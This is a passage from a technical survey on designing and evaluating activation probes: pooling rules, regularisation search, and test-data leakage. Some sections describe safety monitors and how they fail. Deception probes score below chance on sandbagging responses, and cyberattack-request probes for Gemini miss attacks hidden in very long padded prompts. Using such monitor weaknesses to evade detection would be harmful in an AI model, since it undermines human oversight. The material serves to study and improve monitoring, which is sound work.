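- After averaging, the gap is 5/200 = 0.025 and the noise is 1/√200 ≈ 0.071. The gap is now only 0.35 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of about 0.60.
- Taking the highest token score gives an AUROC of about 0.99, because the highest of 200 noise values is typically about 2.7, well below 5.

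The signal would have to be √200 ≈ 14 times stronger to restore the original gap after averaging. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* proves a general version of this for signals in a few randomly placed tokens. For a linear classifier to succeed on texts of L tokens, the signal must grow in proportion to √L, whether the classifier averages the tokens or flattens them. With attention-weighted pooling, the signal only needs to grow with the logarithm of L. At a million tokens, √L is 1,000 and the natural logarithm of L is about 14.

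The noise in the proof is independent across tokens, which is less realistic for a language model. Activations at later tokens can carry information about earlier ones, so evidence from one word may spread through the rest of the text, and averaging may dilute it less than the calculation suggests.

### Satellite images and the safety of averaging

*From Pixels to Patches*, a March 2026 benchmark, is evidence that mean pooling is not always the safest choice for new data, even though a mean-pooled probe has few weights and no location lookup. The benchmark used 27,000 satellite images, each showing one of ten types of land cover, such as forest or housing. Three pretrained models each produced a vector of 64 or 128 numbers for every pixel. The researchers pooled the 4,096 pixel vectors of each image in 13 ways and trained linear probes to predict the land cover. They chose the regularisation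 strength separately for each pooling method, using only training data.

Every probe was tested on a random split and on a geographic split, which separates training and test images by longitude. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three models.

| Pooling | Numbers per image | Random split | Geographic split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, compressed further | fewer than d | 95.4% | 83.9% |
| Mean | d | 96.0% | 87.3% |
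| Maximum | d | 93.2% | 88.9% |
| Mean and maximum | 2d | 96.4% | 91.8% |
| Minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation | 4d | 96.8% | 93.0% |

The four statistics beat the mean by less than 1 point on the random split and by nearly 6 on the geographic split, where they almost halved the error rate. That gain appeared with all three models but varied from 1.8 to 8.8 points.

The random split nearly hides the difference because neighbouring places look alike. Most test images have training images from nearby, so a probe can do well by matching local features such as soil colour or the usual crops. Every pooling rule keeps enough information for that, so all the scores are close to the ceiling. In a new region, the probe needs features that identify housing or forest in any region. The researchers suggest that variation within an image is one such feature, since a residential area may have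 the same average as an industrial one but a more varied mix of roofs, roads and gardens. The random split even gets one ranking backwards, putting the maximum 2.8 points behind the mean, while the geographic split puts it 1.6 points ahead.

The probe with four times as many weights generalised better than the one using only the average, and compressing the average further made generalisation worse. The case for averaging as the safe option assumes that fewer weights help generalisation, which did not hold here. With thousands of training images and at most 512 numbers per image, overfitting was a smaller danger than discarding useful information. The extra statistics didn't bring back the location lookup, because rearranging the pixels leaves all four statistics unchanged. This is only one dataset, and overfitting could be the larger danger with a few hundred labelled images.

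### Which tokens to pool in a language model

In comparisons of pooling rules for text, the best rule varies by task. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) tested six rules on activations from Llama 3.3 70B. The probes detected conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. The researchers trained the probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on six datasets from other sources.

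Attention-weighted pooling did best overall, but only slightly better than the mean and a "softmax" rule that weights each token by the probe's own score. The maximum, and the maximum of averages over 40-token windows, did nearly as well as these three on one set of medical dialogues, perhaps because specific words are enough to classify those dialogues. Using only the last token consistently did poorly. McKenzie and colleagues think the three best rules did well because the stakes of a conversation often depend on its whole context. With few training examples, the mean did best, as one would expect, since it has nothing extra to learn.

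*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), which tries to locate the step at which an AI agent's failed attempt went wrong, also found the last token inferior. On one benchmark, the basic version of its method found the right step 39.2 per cent of the time using activations averaged over each step, and 29.1 per cent using only each step's last token. The researchers suggest that a step's final token mostly reflects what comes next. On another benchmark, the two pooling rules tied for the same model.

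In contrast, *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) got its best results from the last token for environmental content, and from the maximum across tokens for social and governance content. This may be because the environmental task was easy enough for the last token to summarise, while the other two depended on strong signals in a few words.

The pooling rule can also reverse the apparent effect of a change to the text. In a September 2026 experiment, a researcher followed up an earlier failure of deception probes. The probes had learned from role-played deception. When tested on sandbagging (deliberately poor answers), they ranked deceptive responses below honest ones in all five models, with AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273. The role-play was free dialogue and the sandbagging responses were structured multiple-choice answers, so averaging over the whole response might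 have made the probes sensitive to format.

The researcher replaced each sandbagging response with a fixed sentence that gave the same answer, and compared two pooling rules, with a separate probe for each. One rule averaged activations over the whole response, and the other over only its last four tokens. The researcher chose the four-token window during exploratory work on two models, then froze the protocol and ran it on a held-out model, Llama 3.2 3B. The AUROCs on 912 responses were as follows.

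| Tokens averaged | Original response | Fixed template | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The two changes differ by 0.400, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.350 to 0.448. The researcher later found an error in how the training responses were constructed, and correcting it changed the difference to 0.395.

A researcher who used only one of these rules would have concluded that the template helps or that it hurts, depending on the rule. Both probes stayed below 0.5 on the template, so neither worked as a detector. The researcher stresses that the experiment does not prove that format caused the original failure. The template removed the reasoning in the responses as well as their format, and removing only the formatting tags had made little difference in the exploratory work. The held-out model belongs to the same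 family as the one used to choose the window, and had been part of the earlier study. On Gemma 2 9B, from a different family, the template barely changed the whole-response result. The probes may also have used the source of each question as a clue, since the dataset it came from predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.946. The same pattern of results appeared within each dataset, but one had only 21 deceptive examples and another only 29 honest ones, too few to rule out this possibility.

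### Learned pooling

Attention-weighted pooling lets a probe learn which positions matter. Like mean pooling, it ignores the order of the activations. But if the activations themselves encode position, the query can learn to select tokens at a particular position, which makes spatial memorisation possible again.

For image models, *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) compared linear probes with attentive probes on classifying ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. The attentive probes used several learned queries and joined the results. The linear probes took as input each network's summary vector or, if it had none, the average of its patches.

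| Network | What it learned to do | Linear probe | Attentive probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL | remove noise from images | 32.7% | 57.0% |
| SimMIM | fill in hidden patches | 51.5% | 65.1% |
| MAE | fill in hidden patches | 67.7% | 75.6% |
| BYOL | match altered copies of an image | 74.3% | 75.1% |
| DINO | match altered copies of an image | 77.3% | 77.8% |
| CLIP | match images with captions | 82.3% | 83.4% |

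The gains from attentive probes are largest for networks whose training did not require them to summarise the image in one vector. The choice of probe can therefore change which network appears better. BYOL leads MAE by 6.6 points with linear probes but trails it by half a point with attentive ones.

Attentive probes usually have more parameters than linear probes (about 1.4 million against 0.8 million for MAE), but two results suggest that this explains only part of their gains. Replacing the plain average of MAE's patches with an average weighted by a single query, which adds just 768 parameters, raised accuracy from 66.7 to 71.7 per cent. A smaller attentive probe with about 200,000 parameters, a quarter as many as the linear probe, reached 70.3 per cent.

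Learned weights can also concentrate on too few tokens. Finke and colleagues probed small models trained on stories and found that averaging did poorly, probably because it couldn't filter out uninformative tokens. But attention-weighted pooling often put most of its weight on a single token.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind found that very long inputs create a different problem. Their probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Training on long prompts was expensive, so they trained on short ones and tested on prompts padded with code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

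One study compared existing pooling rules with two new ones. MultiMax gives every token several scores, takes the highest value of each score across the text, and adds these values together. The other, a rolling rule, computes an attention-weighted average in every window of ten tokens and takes the highest average.

| Pooling | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
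|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Rolling | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention in training, MultiMax in testing | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |

Mean pooling fails, as the 200-token calculation suggests. Attention pooling fails for a related reason. If 1,000 tokens of an attack are among 900,000 others, each must get 900 times the weight of an ordinary token for the attack to make up half the weighted average. The probe did not learn to weight attack tokens that heavily from its short training prompts.

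Taking the maximum score doesn't dilute the attack, but a longer text has more chances to produce a high score by accident. If the scores were pure noise, a threshold of 4 standard deviations would flag fewer than 1 in 100 texts of 200 tokens, but practically every text of 900,000 tokens. Averaging over ten tokens before taking the maximum smooths out isolated peaks, which helps explain why the rolling rule does well on both counts.

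Some of these failures may come from badly placed thresholds. Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds on validation data without long prompts. A probe that missed nearly every long attack may still have ranked many of them above harmless texts. The linear probe may also have been poorly trained. On other public datasets, where training and test texts were similar, the team's linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.95 for ordinary logistic regression from earlier work. The team attributes this to training settings tuned for larger probes. Attention scored highest on those datasets, at 0.98, so its weakness on long prompts comes from the change in length.

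Learned pooling also makes results depend on chance, because a probe with learned queries can reach different solutions depending on the random seed that sets its starting weights. A linear probe on a fixed pooled vector, trained with the usual penalty, has a single best solution. Kramár and colleagues trained each design with 100 seeds and kept the seed with the lowest validation loss. The next table gives test losses, which are weighted averages of the error rates.

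| Pooling | Median seed | Seed chosen on validation data | Best seed on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, linear probe | 0.064 | 0.062 | 0.061 |
| Attention | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.018 |
| MultiMax | 0.076 | 0.054 | 0.029 |
| Rolling | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.022 |

Choosing the seed on validation data usually helped a little, but the choice of design mattered far more. Selecting by test score would have halved attention's loss and put attention ahead of the rolling rule, as the last column shows. McKenzie and colleagues trained each probe with three seeds and reported the spread, while *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* averages the scores of three attention probes instead of picking one.

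### Choosing and reporting the rule

No pooling rule is best for every task, so researchers should choose one using validation data. In *Frozen but Not Always Accessible*, Datta, Shatabda and Rahman (2026) found that a rule other than the mean was best in 13 of 18 tasks for one DNA model and 14 for another, but in only 2 for a third and none for a fourth.

Those counts come from test scores, so Datta and colleagues label them a measure of sensitivity, not fair estimates of performance. For one model, they also set aside a tenth of the training data, used it to choose among five pooling rules and two types of probe, and then scored the winner on the test data. On most of the seven tasks, the winner's score was close to the best test score in the original comparison. For recognising enhancers, stretches of DNA that boost a gene's activity, it was 0.479, compared with a best of 0.524.

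A better pooling rule doesn't always fix a weak probe. Datta and colleagues suspected that averaging was hiding the short patterns that mark splice sites, where cells cut and rejoin RNA. But even with the best pooling rules, the probes performed far worse than models trained specifically on splice sites.

The best layer can depend on the pooling rule. In *ProbeAct*, the grid worked best at layer 8 of the robot-control model and the last token at layer 20. Choosing a layer with one rule and then switching to another can therefore give a poor result, so a search should cover layers and pooling rules together.

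The validation data must also differ from the training data in the same way as the data in the final test or real use. A random validation split of the satellite images would have given little reason to prefer four statistics to the mean, and validating on short prompts couldn't have shown that attention pooling would miss most long attacks.

McKenzie and colleagues chose attention-weighted pooling for their main probe because it had the highest average AUROC on their development data. They kept it even though the softmax rule scored slightly higher on the test data, and they reported both results. Researchers should also state which tokens they pooled, whether they pooled activations or scores, and whether they used the same rule in training and testing.

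## Regularisation strength and its search on validation data

Pooling reduces the number of weights in a probe, while regularisation constrains their values. The usual form is the L2 penalty, λ‖w‖², which also stops the weights from growing without bound when the training data are separable. Researchers normally try several values of λ and keep the one whose probe scores best on validation data, so the result depends heavily on what those data contain.

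### What the L2 penalty does

The effect is easiest to see in ridge regression, which fits a linear probe by minimising

Σ (yᵢ − w·hᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

Suppose the analyst has subtracted the averages from the labels and activations, so that the bias drops out. A singular value decomposition then splits the activations into perpendicular directions. Each has a singular value s, and s² is the sum of the squared activations along that direction, so s is large where the examples differ a lot. Ridge regression multiplies the part of the unpenalised fit that comes from each direction by

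s² / (s² + λ)

In a direction with little variation, only a large weight can change a probe's scores much. The penalty increases with the size of the weights, so it shrinks the weights in those directions the most. The sum of the factors is the probe's effective number of parameters. The table shows the calculation for four directions.

| s² | Factor at λ = 0 | Factor at λ = 1 | Factor at λ = 100 |
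|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.990 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.909 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.091 | 0.001 |
| Effective parameters | 4 | 2.49 | 0.60 |

The number of effective parameters measures how closely the probe can fit noise. If the labels are random with a variance of 1, it equals the sum, over all examples, of the covariance between each label and the probe's fitted value. With 1,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions, at most 999 singular values are above zero after centring. An unpenalised probe therefore has 1,000 effective parameters including the bias, enough to fit any labels. The penalty reduces this number. Logistic probes have no exact formula of this kind, but the penalty shrinks them in a similar way.

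### Why a stated C or λ means little alone

Some software sets C, the inverse of regularisation strength, so a small C means a strong penalty. The meaning of C also depends on whether the loss is a sum or an average over examples. The popular Python library scikit-learn applies C to the summed loss. Rewritten as an average loss plus λ‖w‖², its penalty is

λ = 1 / (2Cn)

At C = 1, λ is 0.0005 with 1,000 examples and 0.00005 with 10,000. Adding data at a fixed C therefore weakens the penalty relative to the average loss.

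Published formulas do not always match the software. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) reports scikit-learn probes with C = 1, but its formula adds ‖W‖²/(2C) to the average loss. That makes λ = 0.5 for any sample size n, so implementing the formula as printed would give a penalty n times stronger than scikit-learn's. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by adding α‖w‖² to the average loss, so α equals λ.

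The effect of C also depends on the scale of the activations. If every activation is ten times larger, the probe gets the same scores from weights ten times smaller, and the penalty falls by a factor of 100, so a C that looks extreme can be ordinary. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) settled on C = 1,000, which looks like almost no regularisation, for probes on the joined activations of three tokens, but it had rescaled each joined vector to length 1. If each activation has 4,096 entries, a joined vector with standardised entries would have a length of about √12,288 ≈ 111. C = 1,000 on the rescaled vectors is then roughly equivalent to C = 0.08 on standardised ones.

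Standardising every entry on the training data makes settings easier to compare, but it enlarges entries that barely vary and may be mostly noise.

The importance of regularisation strength depends on what researchers want from the probe. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) probed a network that makes predictions from tables, and found that accuracy jumped between its eighth and ninth layers. It refitted the probes on 45 datasets with C from 0.01 to 100, and the jump stayed between 29 and 32 percentage points. A probe's weights can be less stable. Tiwari and colleagues wanted to know which features a truth probe relied on, and excluded a logistic probe from their main analysis because the answer changed with the regularisation setting.

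### L1 and L2

The L1 penalty replaces the sum of squared weights with the sum of their absolute values. It sets many weights to exactly zero, so researchers use it to find small groups of neurons that predict a property. The selection can be arbitrary when neurons are correlated.

Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, and the probe needs a total weight of 2 on them. The L2 penalty is 1² + 1² = 2 for weights of (1, 1) and 4 for (2, 0), so the L2 solution splits the weight equally. The L1 penalty is 2 in both cases, but if one neuron's activations are even 1 per cent larger, the L1 solution puts all the weight on that neuron.

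Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, examined an earlier claim that a few neurons are associated with made-up answers. They asked the language model Gemma 3 4B each question ten times and kept only the questions with ten right or ten wrong answers. They then trained L1 probes on the model's 348,160 neurons to tell the two groups apart. The probes used fewer than ten neurons each and reached AUROCs of 0.81, 0.97 and 0.63 on three sets of questions. The next table shows the results of their checks on the selection, including a repeat run for TriviaQA.

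| Questions | Neurons selected | Strongly correlated with an unselected neuron | Overlap between resampled runs | Also top-ranked under L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

"Strongly correlated" means an absolute correlation above 0.7. The overlap between two runs is the number of neurons selected by both, divided by the number selected by at least one. If both runs select the same number of neurons, an overlap of 0.45 means that 62 per cent of each run's neurons were also selected by the other.

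The probes predict wrong answers, but many other neurons could have predicted them equally well. The intervention results are also open to doubt. Switching off nine selected neurons lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent, while switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2 per cent. Cavus and colleagues report a statistically significant effect, but their test compared the selected neurons with no intervention, not with the random neurons.

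### Low rank, dimension reduction and early stopping

A probe that sorts d-dimensional inputs into K classes has a K × d weight matrix. In a low-rank probe, this matrix is the product of a K × r matrix and an r × d matrix, so the output can depend on only r directions. With 45 parts of speech and 4,096 dimensions, a rank of 5 cuts the number of weights from 184,320 to 20,705. A rank limit has no effect on a linear probe for two classes, which already uses only one direction.

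Dimension reduction shrinks the probe's input instead. In *MotionMEM*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) probed a robot-control model for the robot's next move. They projected the activations onto the 64 directions with the greatest variation, then fitted ridge probes on those. Ridge regression shrinks the weaker directions gradually, whereas this projection removes them entirely, so the probe cannot find a property that lies in them. Because the projection is part of the fitting, Fu and colleagues computed it from training episodes only.

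Early stopping halts training before the probe has fully fitted its data. For gradient descent on half the summed squared error, starting from zero weights, the factor for each direction after t steps of size η is

1 − (1 − ηs²)ᵗ

With the four directions from the first table and η = 0.005, the effective number of parameters is about 1.45 after 10 steps and 3.39 after 1,000. Directions with a large s are learned first, much as ridge regression shrinks them least. A fixed training schedule therefore also regularises the probe, and does so more strongly when the activations are small.

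This hidden regularisation affected a comparison in *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (Johny and Sankoorikal, 2026). CHB-MIT is a set of brain recordings used to test seizure detection. An earlier paper had reported that brief extra training on unlabelled recordings raised the AUROC of probes on two networks by 36.2 and 29.5 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Johny and Sankoorikal started the extra training from the pretrained weights, which the released code had failed to load by default, and corrected how the probe read one of the networks. With these changes, the gains disappeared on the original split.

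One network, BIOT, still seemed to benefit on other splits and on a second dataset, Siena. These probes had trained for a fixed ten passes through the data. The researchers then searched over learning rates and weight decay, a penalty applied during training, and allowed up to 500 passes with early stopping on validation data. The table shows how many AUROC points BIOT gained from the extra training.

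| Data | Fixed training | 16 settings, up to 200 passes | 30 settings, up to 500 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHB-MIT, new splits | +1.9 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Siena | +9.2 | +0.2 | +1.7 |
| Siena, filtered | +4.1 | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| CHB-MIT, original split, rescaled input | +8.8 | +0.9 | +0.6 |

Most of the remaining gain came from undertrained probes. On Siena, the AUROC of BIOT without extra training rose from 51.3 to 73.6 with the longer search, so the comparison under the fixed schedule was between two poor probes.

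Activation scale also affected a comparison between pretrained and untrained BIOT networks. The untrained network's activations were 3.5 to 11 times larger. On the original split, it led by 35 points with the fixed schedule, by 9 with standardised activations, and by 5 with regularised logistic regression.

### The search as an algorithm

A search for λ or C usually has these steps:

1. Standardise the activations using averages and spreads from the training data only.
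2. Fix a grid of strengths in advance, with each value a constant multiple of the last, such as C = 10⁻⁴, 10⁻³, …, 10².
3. Fit a probe on the training data at each strength, and check that the fitting has converged.
4. Score every probe on the validation data with the measure that the study will report.
5. Keep the strength with the best score. If several are tied, take the strongest regularisation.
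6. Refit at that strength, on the training and validation data together if the plan allows it.
7. Score the refitted probe on the test data.

The grid is logarithmic because doubling λ has about the same effect whether it starts at 0.01 or 10, while the effect of adding 1 depends on the starting value. Linear probes are quick enough to fit that a fine grid is practical. In *Diverse Imagenet Models Transfer Better*, Nayman, Golbert and colleagues (2022) tried 45 strengths from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁵ and started each fit from the previous solution to save time.

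Ridge regression does not need a separate validation set. Leaving out one example at a time would normally take n fits, but each left-out error can be calculated from a single fit as

(yᵢ − ŷᵢ) / (1 − gᵢ)

where ŷᵢ is the fitted value and gᵢ is how much it would change per unit change in yᵢ. For centred data, the gᵢ add up to the effective number of parameters, so a flexible probe gets a large correction. Barenholtz chose the strength this way within the training set, using values from 10⁻² to 10³ for some representations and up to 10⁵ for language-model activations. A test score for the whole procedure still needs outer data that played no part in the choice, as in nested cross-validation.

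A probe that stops training before it converges is more restricted than its value of C alone would make it, so convergence needs to be checked. In a further analysis, Johny and Sankoorikal fitted 840 logistic probes, using seven regularisation strengths for each of 120 selections, and confirmed that all of them had converged. None of their eight comparisons with the selected probes showed an improvement from the extra training, though three were too uncertain to rule out a gain of more than 3 points.

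### Choices at the edge of the grid

The 120 selections in that analysis were spread across the grid as follows.

| C | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 10⁻¹ | 1 | 10 | 10² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selections | 39 | 16 | 9 | 13 | 35 | 2 | 6 |

In 45 cases, the selected C was at an edge of the grid, usually the one with the strongest regularisation. No value inside the grid beat the edge value on the validation data in these cases, but this does not show that a better value lies outside the grid. Johny and Sankoorikal made this point and did not widen the grid.

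The shape of the validation curve shows whether the search grid is wide enough. As the penalty on a logistic probe grows, its weights shrink towards zero, but their direction approaches the difference between the two class means. AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks the examples, so it levels off. If the curve is flat at the edge of the grid, a wider grid will add little. If the score is still rising there, the researcher should extend the grid in that direction until the score falls or levels off. Accuracy at a fixed threshold behaves differently, because under a very strong penalty every predicted probability approaches the share of positives and the probe assigns every example to the larger class.

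Researchers should widen the grid of regularisation strengths before they look at any test scores, and widen it for every condition they compare. Otherwise one network may get a better-tuned probe than another.

Counting edge choices can be misleading when a search covers several settings at once. The longer search in the seizure study combined six learning rates with five levels of weight decay. Of the 30 combinations, 18 are on an edge, so random selection would pick one of them 60 per cent of the time. In the study, 864 of 1,010 selections (86 per cent) were on an edge, down from 944 with the smaller grid. The new highest learning rate was used in 428 of the 864, which suggests that the grid was still too narrow in that direction.

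### When examples are scarce

Validation scores depend heavily on chance when there are few examples. With only one positive example, the AUROC is the share of negatives that score below it. If a probe's true AUROC is 0.80, a common approximation puts the standard error of the measured AUROC at about 0.12 with 5 positives and 1,000 negatives. Adding negatives barely reduces this error, because most of it comes from the small number of positives. Comparing two regularisation strengths on the same validation examples cancels some of the noise, but small differences can still be due to chance.

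The original CHB-MIT split had 23,065 ten-second validation windows, but only 100 were positive. Even if those 100 were independent, the standard error of the AUROC would be about 0.027. The uncertainty about new patients was larger, because the positives came from two cases, one of them from a patient who also appeared in the training data. On one of the new splits, three runs had validation AUROCs above 0.86 but test AUROCs of 0.430 to 0.499, at or below chance. Searching for a regularisation strength cannot correct for validation patients who differ this much from the test patients.

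Some researchers avoid the search to save examples. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) fixed C = 1 for linear probes because a real monitor might have no examples of misbehaviour to spare for validation. They tested how well probes work when such examples are rare but normal ones are plentiful. They trained probes to detect spam from Gemma 2 9B's activations and dishonest answers from Llama 3.3 70B's. They varied the number of positive examples, and either used the same number of negatives or kept the negatives at 1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty. Every test set was half positive and half negative.

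The table shows how much the extra negatives changed the average AUROC of the five best probe designs.

| Test data | 1–10 positives | 50–150 positives |
|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | +0.045 | 0.000 |
| Dishonest answers | +0.055 | +0.007 |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | +0.012 | −0.011 |

Extra negatives helped when positives were very scarce, but the benefit hardly carried over to text messages. The share of spam texts caught at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate fell by 3.1 percentage points with 1–10 positives and by 5.9 points with 50–150 positives.

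For the linear probes, however, the comparison also changed the regularisation. Their class-weighted loss gives positives and negatives equal weight overall, but the total weight still equals the number of examples. With 3 positives, that total is 6 for the balanced set and 1,753 for the larger spam set. At C = 1, the penalty on the larger set is therefore 292 times weaker relative to the average loss. Some of the gain may come from this weaker penalty rather than from the extra negatives.

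Tyagi and Heimersheim also report results with C tuned by cross-validation, which largely deals with this problem. But they tuned it on a separate balanced pool of examples and did not count that pool's positives in the stated number. The results therefore show how a well-tuned probe performs when trained on few positives, but they don't show how well someone with only a few positives could tune it.

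They also had a language model write extra spam based on 1 to 10 real examples. Doubling the number of positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 on average, but multiplying it by 10 or 20 made performance worse, which they attribute to overfitting to the style of the generated text.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used validation scores to choose between whole methods. They compared ordinary probes with probes on sparse autoencoder features, which rewrite the activations as a longer list of mostly zero values. In one test they varied the training set from 2 to 1,024 examples, and in others they made the classes unequal or flipped up to half the labels. Adding the sparse autoencoder probes to the candidates did not improve average performance over well-chosen baselines in any of these tests. Kantamneni and colleagues also point out that flipped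 validation labels make the choice of method arbitrary, and that a practitioner would do better to use whatever had worked best on clean data.

### Does strong regularisation make a probe read meaning?

Strong regularisation limits memorisation, but it does not ensure that a probe reads the intended property. The penalty favours directions in which the activations vary a lot, and such a direction may correspond to an artefact.

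Suppose each activation has two numbers. The first represents the meaning and is always +1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones. The second represents an artefact, such as text length, and is either +10 or −10. Its sign matches the label in 90 per cent of examples. The table shows ridge probes fitted with the loss averaged over examples. "Conflicting" examples are positive examples whose artefact is −10. Their score should be above zero.

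| λ | Score, cues agree | Score, cues conflict | Accuracy on a random split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.85 | −0.31 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.74 | −0.66 | 90% |

With no penalty, the probe uses only the meaning. Once λ exceeds about 0.46, the artefact determines the probe's output on every example where the two conflict, because the artefact has larger values and so needs a much smaller weight. If the meaning had the larger values, a strong penalty would suppress the artefact instead.

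Here, tuning on the validation data would select a small λ, because the meaning is a perfect guide and 10 per cent of the examples contain a conflict. If the meaning were harder to read and its number had the right sign in only 80 per cent of examples, tuning would instead select probes that follow the artefact, which are 90 per cent accurate. Tuning therefore offers little protection when the validation data share the training data's quirks. The satellite-image probes in *From Pixels to Patches*, for instance, did worse in new regions despite tuned regularisation.

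Validation data with more conflicts would help in the original example. If half the validation examples had conflicting cues, accuracy would be 100 per cent for λ below 0.46 and 50 per cent above it, so the search would select a λ below 0.46. This works only if the training data also contain some conflicts. If the artefact matches the label in every training example, the score on a conflicting example is −99/(101 + λ), which is negative for every positive λ. The researcher then needs new training examples that separate the two cues.

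## How test data leak into a probe's design

Even when a probe is tuned on validation data, its test score is fair only if the test data played no part in building the probe. Leakage occurs when information about the test data influences the probe or its design. Related items, such as two versions of one prompt, may end up on both sides of the split. Researchers may fit a preprocessing step, such as standardisation, on all the data before splitting them. They may also choose the layer, the pooling rule or the regularisation strength by comparing test scores.

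In their 2023 taxonomy of leakage in machine-learning-based science, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan use the word more broadly, to include features that a model should not have been given and test data that do not represent the population of interest. Those problems need different remedies, since an artefact can mislead a probe even when the test data are kept entirely separate.

### Related items on both sides of the split

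Suppose a dataset has 500 prompts, each in 16 variants that share a label. A researcher shuffles the 8,000 rows and puts 80 per cent in the training set and 20 per cent in the test set. For any test row, each of its 15 siblings has a 20 per cent chance of being in the test set too. The chance that all 15 are there, leaving no sibling in training, is

0.2¹⁵ ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻¹¹

or about 3 in 100 billion. The average test row has 12 siblings in training.

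Variants of one prompt usually have similar activations, so if they appear in both the training and test sets, a probe can memorise a label for each prompt and apply it to the test rows. A group split prevents this by keeping all variants of a prompt in the same set. With 500 prompts, for example, 400 go into training and 100 into the test set, each with all its variants.

The 1,600 test rows then come from only 100 prompts, with 16 variants of each, so they provide less information than 1,600 unrelated rows. If a probe's errors on two variants of the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of its measured accuracy is 1 + 15 × 0.5 = 8.5 times what it would be with unrelated rows. At an accuracy of 0.70, this raises the standard error from 0.011 to 0.033. Confidence intervals should therefore be computed by resampling whole prompts, with all their variants, instead of single rows.

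*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* shows how much related items can affect the test scores of probes for correct medical answers. A language model rewrote each of 500 questions in four styles, and the researchers trained the probes on the textbook style and tested them on the others. At first they tested on all 500 questions, although the probes had trained on textbook versions of 400 of them. They later tested on only the remaining 100. The table shows the average AUROC over four language models.

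| Writing style | All 500 questions | 100 held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook (always held out) | 0.780 | 0.780 |
| Patient | 0.755 | 0.728 |
| Clinical note | 0.704 | 0.631 |
| Colloquial | 0.723 | 0.696 |
| Average drop from textbook | 0.053 | 0.095 |

The overlap did not change the score on textbook questions, but it hid nearly half of the drop, which made the probes seem more robust to changes in style than they were.

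Splitting related items between training and test sets can also lower a probe's score. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (Zhou, 2026) studied models that check photographs of construction sites for hazards. The dataset has 355 pairs of edited images, with the same worker near an excavator in one image and far from it in the other. If a random split puts the near image in the training set and the far one in the test set, a probe that has memorised the scene will wrongly predict "near". Zhou kept both images of a pair in the same fold, so the probes were always tested on new scenes, and their AUROCs were 0.82 and 0.91 for the two models.

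Video data need to be split in larger groups, because consecutive clips are nearly identical. *Have I Seen Enough?* (Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin, 2026) probed video-language models to find out whether their activations indicate that the evidence needed to answer a question has appeared. The standard inputs were 16-second windows that started 2 seconds apart, so neighbouring windows shared 14 seconds of footage. The researchers held out whole videos rather than individual windows.

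Some of the researchers' tests pair two questions about a video with two windows, each containing the evidence for only one question. Every question and every window then appears once with each label, so a probe can't do better than chance from either alone. They kept all four combinations in the same fold. On 1,208 such sets, the AUROC was 0.727.

In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) split images from a driving simulator by town. For most tasks, they trained probes on eight towns, chose the learning rate on a ninth and tested on a tenth. The task of identifying which side of the road a pedestrian is walking on worked in only three towns because the roads elsewhere were too wide. For this task, they report that the training and validation images share two towns, while the test images come from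 the third. The test score still measures performance in a new town, but choosing the learning rate on these validation images favours rates that suit the two training towns.

The right group to split by depends on what the probe should generalise to. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, probed for facts about spelling, such as a word's last letter, and kept each word on one side of the split. They point out that a test word may end in the same token as some training words. The probe could then succeed by recognising the token, and only a split by token would rule that out.

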